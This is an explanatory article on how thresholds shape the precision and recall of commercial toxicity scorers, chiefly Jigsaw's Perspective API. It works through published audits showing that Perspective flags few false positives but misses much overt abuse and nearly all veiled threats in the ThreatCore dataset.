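# Precision and recall in commercial toxicity scoring: why tools such as Perspective API catch overt abuse and miss veiled threats

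## What is a toxicity score, and how does it become a decision?

A toxicity scorer is a service that rates how abusive a text appears, using one or more numbers between 0 and 1. Newspapers, forums and game companies use these services to sort comments that arrive faster than their staff can read them. To turn a score into a decision, someone has to pick a threshold, the score at or above which a text counts as abusive, and decide what happens to texts on either side of it.

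Mistakes follow in both directions. A site that removes harmless comments (over-moderation) takes away people's chance to join a public discussion, and a site that lets abuse through (under-moderation) leaves the targets unprotected. These are the terms of *Lost in Moderation* (2025), by Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, an audit of five commercial services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Jigsaw. Jigsaw's service, Perspective API, has by far the largest public record of the five. (An API, or application programming interface, is a channel through which one program calls another.)

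### Perspective API

Jigsaw, a unit of Google, began in 2010 as Google Ideas and changed its name in 2016. Perspective grew out of a meeting between Jigsaw staff and women whom the Gamergate campaign had harassed online, according to *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021). The staff came away convinced that abuse drives people out of conversations and that human moderators could never read everything. Google and Jigsaw launched the service in 2017 after testing a version at the New York Times. According to Google's launch post, *When computers learn to swear*, moderators at the newspaper were reviewing about 11,000 comments a day before publishing them, and the newspaper could open only about a tenth of its articles to comments.

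That origin shaped the definition. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that is "likely to make ...". Because the definition depends on a comment's effect on the conversation, it covers plain rudeness as well as hatred of a group. Whether toxic comments drive people away is disputed. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which removing toxic posts from social media feeds reduced the time people spent there, which suggests that the same post can repel some readers and keep others engaged.

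Perspective returns a separate score for each attribute a customer requests. The main attribute is TOXICITY, and the others for general use are SEVERE_TOXICITY, IDENTITY_ATTACK, INSULT, PROFANITY, THREAT and SEXUALLY_EXPLICIT. *peRspective* (Votta, 2019), the guide to a software package for calling the service, reproduces Jigsaw's one-line descriptions. SEVERE_TOXICITY is meant for very hateful or aggressive comments and reacts much less to friendly swearing. IDENTITY_ATTACK covers hateful comments that target people because of their identity, and THREAT covers an intention "to inflict pain, injury, or violence" on a person or group. A set of experimental attributes, built on moderation decisions at the New York Times, includes UNSUBSTANTIAL, for trivial comments, and LIKELY_TO_REJECT, for comments the newspaper's moderators would probably reject.

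A score estimates how likely a reader is to see the attribute in the text. Rieder and Skop stress that it does not measure severity. A mild insult that nearly everyone recognises can score above a grave threat that only half of readers would notice. A score of 0.8 also does not guarantee an 80% chance that a comment is abusive. For that, the scores would have to be calibrated, meaning that about 80% of texts scoring 0.8 are abusive. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* points out that Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores against a dataset that was half toxic and half non-toxic. Hardly any comment section is so evenly split, and where abuse is rarer, probably fewer than 80% of the comments scoring 0.8 are abusive.

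The service was free and eventually covered 18 languages. Jigsaw (2021) reported 500 million requests a day and listed users including the New York Times, El País, Le Monde, the commenting companies Coral and OpenWeb, and the gaming platform FACEIT. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Some used it to remove toxic text from language models' training data or to score the models' output.

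Perspective closes on December 31, 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI and falling demand for a standalone tool of this kind. Jigsaw stopped taking new access requests in February 2026 and offers customers no direct help moving to another service. So that researchers can still study the tool, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets.

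### From comment to action

A website that receives a comment sends the text to Perspective with the names of the attributes it wants scored. Perspective scores the text without seeing the article, the earlier comments or any information about the writer. It uses only the first 501 characters, a limit that Jigsaw does not mention in its published documentation, and replies in about a tenth of a second. When Votta submitted a sample complaint ending "The commenter is just an idiot", it scored 0.93 on TOXICITY, 0.96 on INSULT and 0.53 on SEVERE_TOXICITY.

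Suppose the website is a newspaper running Coral, the commenting software now owned by Vox Media. An early page of Coral's documentation, *Toxic Comments*, describes how the software uses the score. The newspaper sets a threshold, which is 0.8 by default. Since 0.93 is above 0.8, the writer sees a warning and can reword the comment. The software publishes the new version if it scores below the threshold. Otherwise, it holds the comment in a queue, where a moderator sees the score and accepts or rejects the comment.

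Changing the threshold or the attribute can change the outcome. Another of Votta's samples, "What the hell is going on?", scored about 0.6 on TOXICITY. It would be published immediately at a threshold of 0.8 but would trigger a warning at 0.5. If the newspaper had applied its 0.8 threshold to SEVERE_TOXICITY instead, the remark about the idiot would also have been published.

Other customers act on the score differently. FACEIT uses it to issue warnings or bans, which players can appeal to a human moderator. The New York Times built a tool called Moderator, which uses the scores to rank comments for its staff and to approve those most likely to pass a manual review. Because a low score can trigger approval, abuse that scores low may be published before any moderator has read it. *Lost in Moderation* also describes a cascade, in which people review only comments close to the threshold, and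 full automation, the cheapest option, in which a site with few resources deletes everything above the threshold. Jigsaw advises against full automation because its models will always make some mistakes.

In all of these cases the customer sets the threshold. Vendors and software makers influence the choice through defaults, such as Coral's 0.8, and through advice, such as Jigsaw's suggestion of values between 0.7 and 0.9 for research, but the service doesn't enforce a particular value. Perspective's precision and recall therefore depend on the threshold and on the collection of texts being scored. Even when both are fixed, the figures can change, because Jigsaw has retrained the model over the years. It has not published a log of the changes.

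### Counting the errors

A decision about whether to flag a comment has four possible outcomes. A true positive is an abusive comment that the tool flags, and a false positive is a harmless comment that it flags. A false negative is an abusive comment that it misses, and a true negative is a harmless comment that it leaves alone. The table below applies these terms to 1,000 invented comments, of which 100 are abusive, first at a threshold of 0.8 and then at 0.5.

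| | How to compute it | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | count | 40 | 70 |
| False negatives | count | 60 | 30 |
| False positives | count | 5 | 45 |
| True negatives | count | 895 | 855 |
| Precision | true positives ÷ all flagged comments | 40/45 = 89% | 70/115 = 61% |
| Recall | true positives ÷ all abusive comments | 40/100 = 40% | 70/100 = 70% |
| False negative rate | false negatives ÷ all abusive comments | 60/100 = 60% | 30/100 = 30% |
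| False positive rate | false positives ÷ all harmless comments | 5/900 = 0.6% | 45/900 = 5% |
| Prevalence | abusive comments ÷ all comments | 100/1,000 = 10% | 100/1,000 = 10% |
| Accuracy | correct decisions ÷ all comments | 935/1,000 = 93.5% | 925/1,000 = 92.5% |

Precision is the share of flagged comments that are abusive, and it matters most to people whose comments the tool flags. Recall is the share of abusive comments that the tool flags, and it matters most to the targets of abuse. The false negative rate is one minus recall. Prevalence is the share of all comments that are abusive. It doesn't depend on the tool, so it stays at 10% at any threshold.

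Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 flags 70 more comments, 30 of them abusive and 40 harmless. Recall rises and precision falls. Lowering the threshold can never reduce recall, because every comment flagged before is still flagged. It usually reduces precision, though not necessarily at every step.

The false positive rate is easy to confuse with the share of flags that are wrong. At a threshold of 0.5, the tool flags only 5% of harmless comments, yet 45 of its 115 flags, or 39%, are mistakes. Harmless comments outnumber abusive ones nine to one, so flagging even a small percentage of them produces a large share of the flags.

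Accuracy is a poor guide for the same reason. A tool that flagged nothing would be right about the 900 harmless comments and score 90%. At a prevalence of 1%, it would score 99%. In the table, accuracy even falls slightly when the threshold drops, because the tool catches 30 more abusive comments but wrongly flags 40 more harmless ones. Many papers instead report the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which ignores true negatives. It rises from 0.55 to 0.65 when the threshold drops. But F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, which doesn't suit a site where one kind of error matters more than the other.

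All of these measures rely on human raters to decide which comments are abusive, and raters often disagree. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), participants disagreed in some respect about 85% of the comments they rated. Even when they agreed that a comment was toxic, they could differ over whether it was, for example, a threat or an insult. Precision and recall are always measured against some group's labels, so some of a tool's apparent errors may reflect disagreement among readers.

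### Measures that cover every threshold

Because precision and recall change with the threshold, researchers also report figures that do not depend on it. The most common is AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen abusive text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. (AUC stands for "area under the curve", where the curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold.) The 1,000 invented comments form 90,000 pairs of one abusive and one harmless comment, and an AUC of 0.95 would mean that the abusive comment scores higher in 85,500 of them. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so if a vendor halved every score, AUC would not change, but a site with its threshold at 0.8 would never flag anything again. A tool can therefore have a high AUC and still have very low recall at the threshold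 a site uses.

AUC also does not depend on prevalence, which is why some papers prefer average precision, the area under the curve of precision against recall. A simple way to compute it is to sort the texts from highest score to lowest, calculate the precision of the list down to each abusive text, and average the results. If the abusive texts among five comments rank first, second and fifth, the precisions are 1/1, 2/2 and 3/5, and their average is 0.87. If there are twice as many harmless comments with the same scores, the last abusive comment moves from fifth place to seventh and its precision becomes 3/7. Average precision drops to 0.81 because of the extra false alarms, whereas AUC is 0.67 in both cases. The drawback is that values from datasets with different prevalence are not comparable, since random scoring gives an average precision roughly equal to the prevalence.

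### Overt abuse, veiled threats and the conservative failure mode

The 100 abusive comments in the table could include both overt abuse and veiled threats. Overt abuse is abuse that a reader can recognise from the words alone, such as a slur, an insult or a stated intent to kill. A veiled threat conveys an intent to harm without using violent words. "I will break your legs" is overt, while "I know which school your daughter goes to" contains no objectionable word and is menacing because of who sends it, to whom, and what happened beforehand. Research papers usually call veiled threats implicit threats. *ThreatCore* (Bruni, Bardazzi and Tesconi, 2026), a set of labelled texts for testing detectors, separates explicit threats, implicit threats and texts that are not threats. Jigsaw's description of the THREAT attribute doesn't mention violent words, so it seems to cover veiled threats as much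 as overt ones.

Research on hate speech makes a similar distinction. The instructions for raters who labelled tweets for *Latent Hatred* (2021) tied explicit hate to offensive keywords and described implicit hate as a subtler attack that doesn't use them. Implicit hate often takes the form of stereotypes, sarcasm or metaphor. It overlaps with veiled threats, but a sneer at a religious group may threaten nobody, and someone can make a veiled threat against a neighbour for reasons unrelated to any group. A tool's recall on implicit hate is therefore only indirect evidence of its recall on veiled threats.

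When a tool is seldom wrong about what it flags but misses most abuse, we can call this the conservative failure mode. The invented tool is in this mode at a threshold of 0.8, where its precision is 89% and its recall is 40%. Of the 60 abusive comments it misses, 30 score between 0.5 and 0.8. The site can catch these by lowering the threshold, but it will also flag 40 more harmless comments. The other 30 score below 0.5. If they score 0.05, the same as greetings and remarks about the weather, no usable threshold will separate them from harmless speech, and the fault lies in the model.

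## How much abuse does Perspective miss as the threshold rises?

In *Watch Your Language* (Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric, 2023), Perspective missed 73% of the toxic comments at a threshold of 0.7, the bottom of the range that Jigsaw suggests for research, and 95% at 0.9. The study compared Perspective with several language models on 10,000 comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan, half of them toxic.

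### How the test worked

The comments came from the 107,620 collected for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, the 2021 survey whose raters disagreed so often. The survey team gathered them between December 2019 and August 2020 and recruited 17,280 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person rated 20 comments on a five-point scale: not at all, slightly, moderately, very or extremely toxic. Five people rated each comment. They saw it without the surrounding thread, so they had no more context than Perspective has.

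Kumar and colleagues turned each comment's five ratings into a yes or no by taking the median. A comment counted as toxic if its median rating was "moderately toxic" or higher, so at least three of the five raters had to choose one of the top three grades. A comment that two raters found extremely toxic and three found slightly toxic counted as harmless.

The survey team chose comments by their Perspective TOXICITY scores rather than at random, because a random sample of tweets contains little abuse and ratings cost money. A pilot with 800 comments had shown that raters mostly agreed about comments scoring below 0.3 or above 0.9 and agreed least about those in the middle, so the team took more from the middle. Half of the final collection had scored between 0.5 and 0.8, and only 5% had scored 0.9 or more. Kumar and colleagues later drew 5,000 toxic and 5,000 non-toxic comments from this collection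 and scored them again with the version of Perspective running at the time.

Because of how it was sampled, the collection has less of the blatant abuse that scores above 0.9 than an ordinary comment section would, which limits measured recall at that threshold. Recall would probably be higher than 5% on a site where most of the abuse consists of slurs.

### The rates as counts

Kumar and colleagues reported precision and recall for TOXICITY at three thresholds and for SEVERE_TOXICITY at one. Each half of the sample contains 5,000 comments, so the other columns of this table can be calculated from precision and recall.

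| Attribute and threshold | Precision | Recall | Toxic comments caught | Toxic comments missed | Harmless comments flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOXICITY, 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 3,050 | 1,950 | about 1,440 | 29% |
| TOXICITY, 0.7 | 0.76 | 0.27 | 1,350 | 3,650 | about 430 | 9% |
| TOXICITY, 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 250 | 4,750 | about 20 | 0.4% |
| SEVERE_TOXICITY, 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 100 | 4,900 | about 4 | 0.1% |

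In the row for 0.7, recall of 0.27 means that Perspective caught 0.27 × 5,000 = 1,350 toxic comments. Those were 76% of the comments it flagged (precision of 0.76), so it flagged 1,350 ÷ 0.76 = 1,776 in all. The other 426 were harmless, which gives a false positive rate of 426 ÷ 5,000 = 8.5%. These counts are approximate because the published rates have only two decimal places. The 250 at a threshold of 0.9 could be anything from 225 to 275.

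The trade-off worsens as the threshold rises. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.7 avoids about 1,010 false alarms but misses 1,700 more toxic comments, or 1.7 for each false alarm avoided. Raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 avoids only about 400 false alarms but misses another 1,100 toxic comments, or 2.7 for each. Coral's default threshold of 0.8 lies between 0.7 and 0.9, so its recall on these comments would be between 5% and 27%.

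The threshold also changes how many toxic comments a researcher counts. The raters found 5,000 in this sample, but someone counting them with Perspective would report about 4,490 at a threshold of 0.5 and about 1,780 at 0.7. *Watching the AI Watchdogs* (2025), a fairness audit of moderation services, applied 0.5 to every service that returned scores, then repeated part of the analysis at 0.7 because that is the minimum recommended for Perspective.

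The SEVERE_TOXICITY result shows that a threshold on one attribute does not carry over to another. A threshold of 0.5 is lenient for TOXICITY but very strict for SEVERE_TOXICITY, because most SEVERE_TOXICITY scores lie close to zero. *Towards Safer Social Media Platforms* (2025) reports this pattern and uses TOXICITY partly because of it. In this test, 0.5 on SEVERE_TOXICITY was stricter than 0.9 on TOXICITY.

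### Why precision usually rises and recall never does

A higher threshold only removes comments from the flagged pile, so recall can fall or stay level but never rise. What happens to precision depends on which comments drop out. Subtracting one row of the table from the next gives the make-up of each band of scores:

| TOXICITY score | Toxic comments | Harmless comments | Share that is toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
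| Below 0.5 | 1,950 | about 3,560 | 35% |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 1,700 | about 1,010 | 63% |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 1,100 | about 400 | 73% |
| 0.9 and above | 250 | about 20 | 92% |

At a threshold of 0.5, 68% of flagged comments are toxic. Raising the threshold to 0.7 drops the comments that score between 0.5 and 0.7, of which 63% are toxic, and precision rises to 76%. Precision rises whenever the dropped comments contain a smaller share of abuse than the flagged comments as a whole, as they normally do when a scorer ranks comments sensibly.

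Raising the threshold can also lower precision, most easily when few comments still score above it. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, the comment "holy shit, you are perfect!" scored 0.83, although none of its raters found it at all toxic. If a site had flagged only that comment and one real insult scoring 0.75, raising its threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 would leave only the compliment flagged and cut precision from 50% to zero.

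At a threshold of 0.7, Perspective missed 3,650 toxic comments. Of these, 1,700 scored between 0.5 and 0.7, and a site could catch them by lowering the threshold to 0.5, which would add about 1,010 false alarms. The other 1,950, or 39% of all toxic comments in the sample, scored below 0.5, where harmless comments outnumber toxic ones almost two to one.

Perspective's AUC on this sample was 0.76, so the harmless comment outscored the toxic one in roughly a quarter of pairs. (The newer language models in the same test reached 0.77 to 0.81.) With that much overlap, no threshold gives both high precision and high recall. Only the extreme top of the scale is nearly free of harmless comments, and few toxic comments score that high.

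### Why people choose high thresholds anyway

Some people want a set with few false positives. A researcher studying how abusive accounts behave needs to know that the accounts really are abusive, and can tolerate missing many others as long as the ones that remain are typical. A site that deletes comments automatically also wants few false positives, because nobody will check the decision before it takes effect.

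Of the five services that Hartmann and colleagues audited in *Lost in Moderation*, only Perspective came with advice on choosing a threshold, which was to set it high. Discourse, which makes forum software, also described the default thresholds in its Perspective plugin as "reasonably high". The plugin let forums switch to the severe toxicity model. Discourse gave the example of an affectionate message containing a swear word, which the standard model would flag at the default settings and the severe model would not. The severe model is clearly better for that message, but in the test above it missed 98% of toxic comments.

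A vendor probably has another reason to avoid false alarms, which is that they are easier to notice than misses, though this is an inference and Jigsaw has not described its reasoning in these terms. Someone whose comment is wrongly flagged knows it was harmless and can complain about the tool. A missed comment looks the same as a harmless one unless its target reports it.

Researchers can overlook misses in much the same way. *Toxicity Begets Toxicity* (2025), a study of political podcasts, took its threshold of 0.7 from Perspective's documentation and then tested it. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, agreed that 86% of the flagged segments the researchers examined were toxic, and two other models agreed with Perspective in nearly 93% of cases above 0.7. The researchers concluded that the threshold was reasonable. But every segment in these checks had scored above 0.7, so the checks measured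 only precision. The results would have looked the same whether recall was 90% or 10%. The researchers would have had to label a sample of the segments Perspective left unflagged to estimate recall.

### How far the high precision holds

The test supports the claim that Perspective is seldom wrong when it flags a comment, but only at high thresholds. At a threshold of 0.5, 32% of its flags were wrong. Random flagging would have been wrong 50% of the time, because half the sample was toxic. Abuse is much rarer in most real comment sections, so every precision figure in the table is higher than it would be there.

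Precision also depends on where the researchers drew the line between toxic and harmless. In the full collection, 53% of comments had a median rating of "not at all toxic". Between 21% and 23% reached "moderately toxic" or higher, to judge from the survey's results for each band of scores. The remaining quarter had a median of "slightly toxic" and counted as harmless. If Kumar and colleagues drew their harmless half at random, nearly a third of it had a median of "slightly toxic". Some of the 430 false alarms at a threshold of 0.7 must be these comments. Counting them as toxic would raise precision and probably lower recall further, because mild abuse tends to score lower.

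A more serious problem is that the same comments once gave nearly the opposite result. Kumar and colleagues cite the 2021 survey as noting that Perspective favours precision over recall, but that survey, *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, concluded that Perspective "favors false positives over false negatives". Its raters found only about half of the comments scoring 0.9 or more to be toxic, whereas precision in the 2023 test was 92%. The 2023 test's balanced sample explains part of the gap. With that test's error rates and the survey's original mix of comments, about 22% of them toxic, precision at 0.9 would be about 77%.

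Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the model, which Jigsaw replaced between the survey and the 2023 test. In a rough comparison based on the survey's results by score band, the earlier version gave 53% to 59% of toxic comments and 28% to 30% of harmless ones a score of at least 0.7. (These are ranges because the survey's accuracy table does not separate toxic from harmless comments in the band from 0.7 to 0.8.) In the 2023 test, the later version scored 27% of toxic comments and 9% of harmless ones that high. At a threshold of 0.5, its recall was 61% and its false positive rate was 29%, close to the earlier version's results at 0.7. A site that kept its threshold at 0.7 throughout could have lost about half its recall on comments like these.

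Some of this drop may come from how the comments were sampled. The survey team chose many of them because the earlier version had scored them fairly high, and a new model will not repeat all of the old one's overestimates. But the number of texts labelled toxic also fell by 49% in RealToxicityPrompts, a large set of sentence openings for testing whether language models produce toxic text, when Pozzobon and colleagues (2023) rescored it with a later version of Perspective. About 10,000 openings went from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 went the other way, according to Hartmann and colleagues' review of research that used Perspective.

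At the same nominal threshold, the earlier version of Perspective caught more abuse than the later one and raised many more false alarms. Its tendency to miss abuse rather than raise false alarms therefore depends partly on when someone used the service.

### Later tests on other data

The 2023 test is now old and covers one collection of comments. More recently, Weber, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Guardians*, ran the version of Perspective available in June 2024 on 1,592 reader comments from German newspapers. Annotators, including professional moderators, had labelled 329 of these as hate speech, using a broad definition that included insults, vulgar abuse, threats and harassment as well as attacks on groups. The rule for flagging was also generous, since a comment had to exceed the threshold on only one of six attributes.

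The team then doubted the labels, so they asked three annotators to recheck about 310 comments on which GPT-4o had disagreed with the original label. The annotators did not see the earlier labels. Their majority vote changed the labels of 201 comments, mostly from harmless to hateful, which raised the number of hateful comments to 401. The researchers then repeated the whole test.

| Threshold | Precision, original labels | Recall, original labels | Precision, revised labels | Recall, revised labels |
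|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38 | 45% | 47% | 72% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 59% | 28% | 83% | 27% |
| 0.8 | 86% | 1.8% | 100% | 1.5% |

At 0.8, Perspective caught 6 hateful comments, missed 323 and flagged 1 harmless one, so its precision of 86% is based on only seven flags. In the second run, it no longer flagged the harmless comment, and precision rose to 100% on the remaining six. Recall is much more reliable because it is based on more than 300 misses. Even if a few dozen of those labels were wrong, recall would remain close to 2%.

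At the lower thresholds, precision rose by 24 to 27 percentage points between the two runs, while recall changed by less than 6 points. The new labels don't explain all of the rise. Judging by the rates, Perspective flagged about 340 comments at 0.38 in the first run and about 290 in the second, though the two sets differed by only one comment. The service, or the way the researchers called it, had probably changed as well. The label review also covered only comments where GPT-4o disagreed with the original label, which favours GPT-4o in any comparison and leaves errors it shared with the original annotators uncorrected.

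Weber and colleagues report that the moderators involved cared more about recall than precision. They review every comment by hand anyway, so a false alarm does little harm, but a miss may leave hate speech on the page. A threshold in Jigsaw's recommended range would make the tool almost useless to them.

Lowering the threshold does not always produce good results. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Gervais, Dye and Chin, who compared Perspective's scores with human judgements of incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress. The best F1 across all thresholds was 0.33. An F1 that low could mean that precision and recall are both 33%, or that precision is 90% and recall about 20%, but they cannot both be high. Part of this failure arises because Jigsaw did not build Perspective to measure political incivility, which differs from toxicity and can be expressed in polite words.

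Other detectors are sensitive to the threshold in different ways. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) plots F1 against the threshold for several hate speech detectors. For some, F1 hardly changes across a wide range of thresholds. For others, F1 peaks sharply and many scores fall in the middle of the scale, so a small change in the threshold upsets the balance between precision and recall. A third group gives most texts low scores and therefore does best at low thresholds. With these detectors, a common threshold such as 0.7 would miss most of the hate speech they could catch at a lower one.

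## How many veiled threats does Perspective catch?

Perspective caught about 25 of 4,920 veiled threats, or 0.5%, when Bruni and colleagues tested it on ThreatCore, the dataset they published in May 2026. It did better on explicit threats but still missed 78% of them. The test used Perspective's THREAT attribute instead of TOXICITY, and ThreatCore labels each kind of threat separately. Earlier studies by Kumar and colleagues and by Weber and colleagues measured toxicity and hate speech as a whole, so we can't tell from their results how many of the missed comments were threats.

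### What counts as a threat

Bruni and colleagues define a threat as a text that expresses an intent to do violent harm. They class threats as explicit or veiled, and count any other text as a non-threat, even if it is rude or hateful. In one of their experiments, a language model had to identify the actor, the harmful action and the victim (a person, group or animal) before classifying a text.

"He needs to be tortured" is an explicit threat in ThreatCore, although the writer doesn't say who should do it. A message such as "I know which school your daughter goes to" would fit the description of a veiled threat. "Lock her up!!" and "All the FBI should be put in prison" are non-threats, presumably because the writers are calling for legal punishment rather than violence.

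Someone who writes "He needs to be tortured" wants violence but doesn't say they plan to carry it out. A rater following Jigsaw's description of THREAT, which requires an intention to inflict harm, could reasonably decide the comment isn't a threat. Some of Perspective's misses on explicit threats may come from this difference in definition.

### Relabelling older datasets

Researchers had published many collections of texts labelled for threats, but they didn't agree on what counted as a threat. Bruni and colleagues took 15,691 texts from these collections and relabelled them under their own definition. *Latent Hatred*, a collection of tweets mostly from American hate groups and their followers, had 666 texts labelled "threatening". Bruni and colleagues reclassified 453 of them, or 68%, as non-threats.

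The mismatch probably has more to do with the deliberately broad definition in *Latent Hatred* than with careless labelling. The definition covers a commitment to someone's "pain, injury, damage, loss, or violation of rights". The paper's example, "All immigration of non-whites should be ended", calls for taking away opportunities and mentions no violence. The sampling method may have added to the mismatch. The researchers first found only 57 threatening tweets, so they trained a classifier on their labelled tweets, used it to search 364,300 more for likely candidates, and added texts from two other datasets. Expert annotators then labelled the new material, which brought the total to 666.

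Bruni and colleagues found fewer than 800 veiled threats when they relabelled the older collections, so they added 6,073 machine-written texts, most of them veiled threats, and labelled these by hand as well. The finished dataset has 21,764 texts. Based on the published share of each class, about 7,550 are explicit threats, 4,920 are veiled threats and 9,300 are non-threats.

Two annotators labelled the texts and agreed closely. Their kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.91 for the existing texts and 0.964 for the machine-written ones. Kappa is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. With classes of about these sizes, a kappa of 0.91 means the annotators chose the same label for roughly 94 texts in 100. The experts who sorted the tweets in *Latent Hatred* into types of implicit hate reached only 0.55 to 0.61, though they had more categories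 to choose from.

### Results at a threshold of 0.7

Bruni and colleagues treated a text as a threat if its THREAT score passed 0.7. Perspective's recall was 0.221 on explicit threats and 0.005 on veiled ones, and it left 0.993 of the non-threats unflagged. Multiplying these rates by the class sizes gives approximate counts:

| Class | Texts | Flagged | Not flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
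| Explicit threats | 7,550 | 1,670 | 5,880 | 22.1% |
| Veiled threats | 4,920 | 25 | 4,895 | 0.5% |
| Non-threats | 9,300 | 65 | 9,235 | 0.7% |
| All texts | 21,770 | 1,760 | 20,010 | 8.1% |

(The total differs slightly from 21,764 because the class sizes are rounded.)

Across both kinds of threat, Perspective flagged 1,695 of 12,470 threats, a recall of about 14%. About 96% of its flags were correct. Kumar and colleagues also found high precision and low recall for TOXICITY at the same threshold, but the pattern was less extreme. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different texts and attributes.

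Explicit threats, in which the writer openly names the violence, make up more than half of the 10,775 misses. Perspective missed between three and four explicit threats for each one it caught. So the claim that it handles overt abuse well is true of its precision but not its recall, at least for threats at this threshold.

Perspective's result on veiled threats is worse than low recall alone would suggest. It flagged 0.5% of veiled threats and 0.7% of non-threats, so a text containing a veiled threat was no more likely to be flagged than one containing no threat. With so few flags, the small gap between the two rates could easily be chance. Either way, a site using this threshold would catch veiled threats no better than if it flagged the same number of texts at random.

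In their overall comparison of methods, Bruni and colleagues give Perspective a recall of 0.406, the unweighted average of its recall on the three classes. This average can hide how few threats Perspective catches, because most of it comes from correctly leaving non-threats unflagged. A tool that never flagged anything would average 0.333, with a recall of 0 on both threat classes and 1 on non-threats.

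### Where the published precision of 0.283 comes from

Bruni and colleagues also report precision separately for explicit threats (0.962) and veiled threats (0.283). Jigsaw lists only one threat attribute, so Perspective can flag a text as a threat but not specifically as a veiled one. Precision on veiled threats alone therefore has no obvious meaning.

The counts suggest that Bruni and colleagues compared each kind of threat with the non-threats and left out the other kind. This is a reconstruction, since they don't describe such a method. The table shows the result it would give, next to the result of dividing by all of Perspective's flags.

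| Class | Published precision | Compared with non-threats only | Divided by all flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit threats | 0.962 | 1,670 ÷ (1,670 + 65) = 0.963 | 1,670 ÷ 1,760 = 0.949 |
| Veiled threats | 0.283 | 25 ÷ (25 + 65) = 0.278 | 25 ÷ 1,760 = 0.014 |

Counting only non-threats as false positives gives results within rounding error of both published values. With 26 veiled threats and 66 non-threats flagged, the results match exactly, and those counts also fit the published recall. Dividing by all flags instead gives 0.014 for veiled threats, far from the published 0.283.

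The precision for the non-threat class supports the same counts. It is 0.462, meaning that 46.2% of the texts Perspective left unflagged were non-threats. The counts above give the same share, 9,235 of 20,010. The two figures match only if the unflagged texts include missed threats of both kinds.

The precision of 0.283 is another sign that Perspective's flags carried no information about veiled threats. Veiled threats make up 35% of the texts when only they and the non-threats are counted, so random flagging would have had a precision of about 0.35, slightly better than Perspective's. The 0.283 is not the share of all flagged texts that were veiled threats, which was only about 1.4%, or the share of flags that were correct, which was about 96%.

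### Would human-written threats change the result?

About 84% of the veiled threats in ThreatCore are machine-written. Bruni and colleagues acknowledge that such texts may differ from real ones in length, vocabulary or style. Close agreement between annotators doesn't remove that problem and may even result from it, because a text generated as an implicit threat may be a clearer example than anything a real person would post.

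Perspective must also have missed nearly all the veiled threats written by people. If 84% of the 4,920 veiled threats are machine-written, people wrote about 790. Perspective caught about 25 veiled threats in total, so even if all of those were human-written, its recall on human-written veiled threats would be only about 3%, and still below 4% after allowing for rounding in the published figures.

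The texts probably also contain enough information for a model to recognise at least some of the veiled threats. Most of the language models that Bruni and colleagues ran on the same texts caught more than half of the threats, though with many more false alarms than Perspective.

ThreatCore may be easier than real life in one respect. Some veiled threats can be understood only by their target, because they refer to an earlier argument or a past assault. A dataset of separate texts is unlikely to contain many of these, since an annotator who saw only the text would have no reason to label it a threat.

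### One threshold and a narrow set of labels

Bruni and colleagues tested Perspective at a single threshold, 0.7, which they took from earlier work. *AMAQA* (Bruni, Avvenuti and colleagues, 2025), which presents a dataset for testing question-answering systems, had used the same rule to label 1.1 million Telegram messages. It cited *Mapping the Italian Telegram Ecosystem* (Alvisi, Tardelli and Tesconi, 2025), which followed Jigsaw's guidelines in choosing 0.7 but applied it to TOXICITY and IDENTITY_ATTACK, not to THREAT.

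A threshold that suits TOXICITY may be far too strict for THREAT, as it was for SEVERE_TOXICITY. The ThreatCore results don't show whether the 5,880 missed explicit threats scored 0.65 or 0.05. If many scored just below 0.7, a lower threshold would catch them, and since Perspective flagged only 0.7% of non-threats, most sites could tolerate some extra false alarms. In principle, a lower threshold could also help catch veiled threats. They were no more likely than non-threats to score above 0.7, but they could still have higher scores on average below that point. It's impossible to tell without results at other thresholds or an AUC.

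The test also covers only one attribute. A newspaper that screens comments with TOXICITY might catch some threats because they also contain an insult. A site could flag comments that pass the threshold on any of several attributes, as Weber and colleagues did. That would help least with veiled threats that contain no rude words.

High agreement between two annotators shows that they applied the definition consistently, but other readers might classify the texts differently. People who have received veiled threats may be the most likely to recognise them. The texts are also all in English.

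The non-threats in ThreatCore are also unusual. They come from collections of hateful and abusive material, and some had previously been labeled as threats, so they are harder to tell from threats than ordinary conversation is. Perspective flagged 0.7% of them as threats, compared with 0.2% of the Telegram messages in *AMAQA* (2,509 of 1,146,690). Its false positive rate on everyday messages is therefore probably lower than the ThreatCore figure. Even so, the measured precision of 96% can't be carried over to a real site, because 57% of the texts in ThreatCore are threats.

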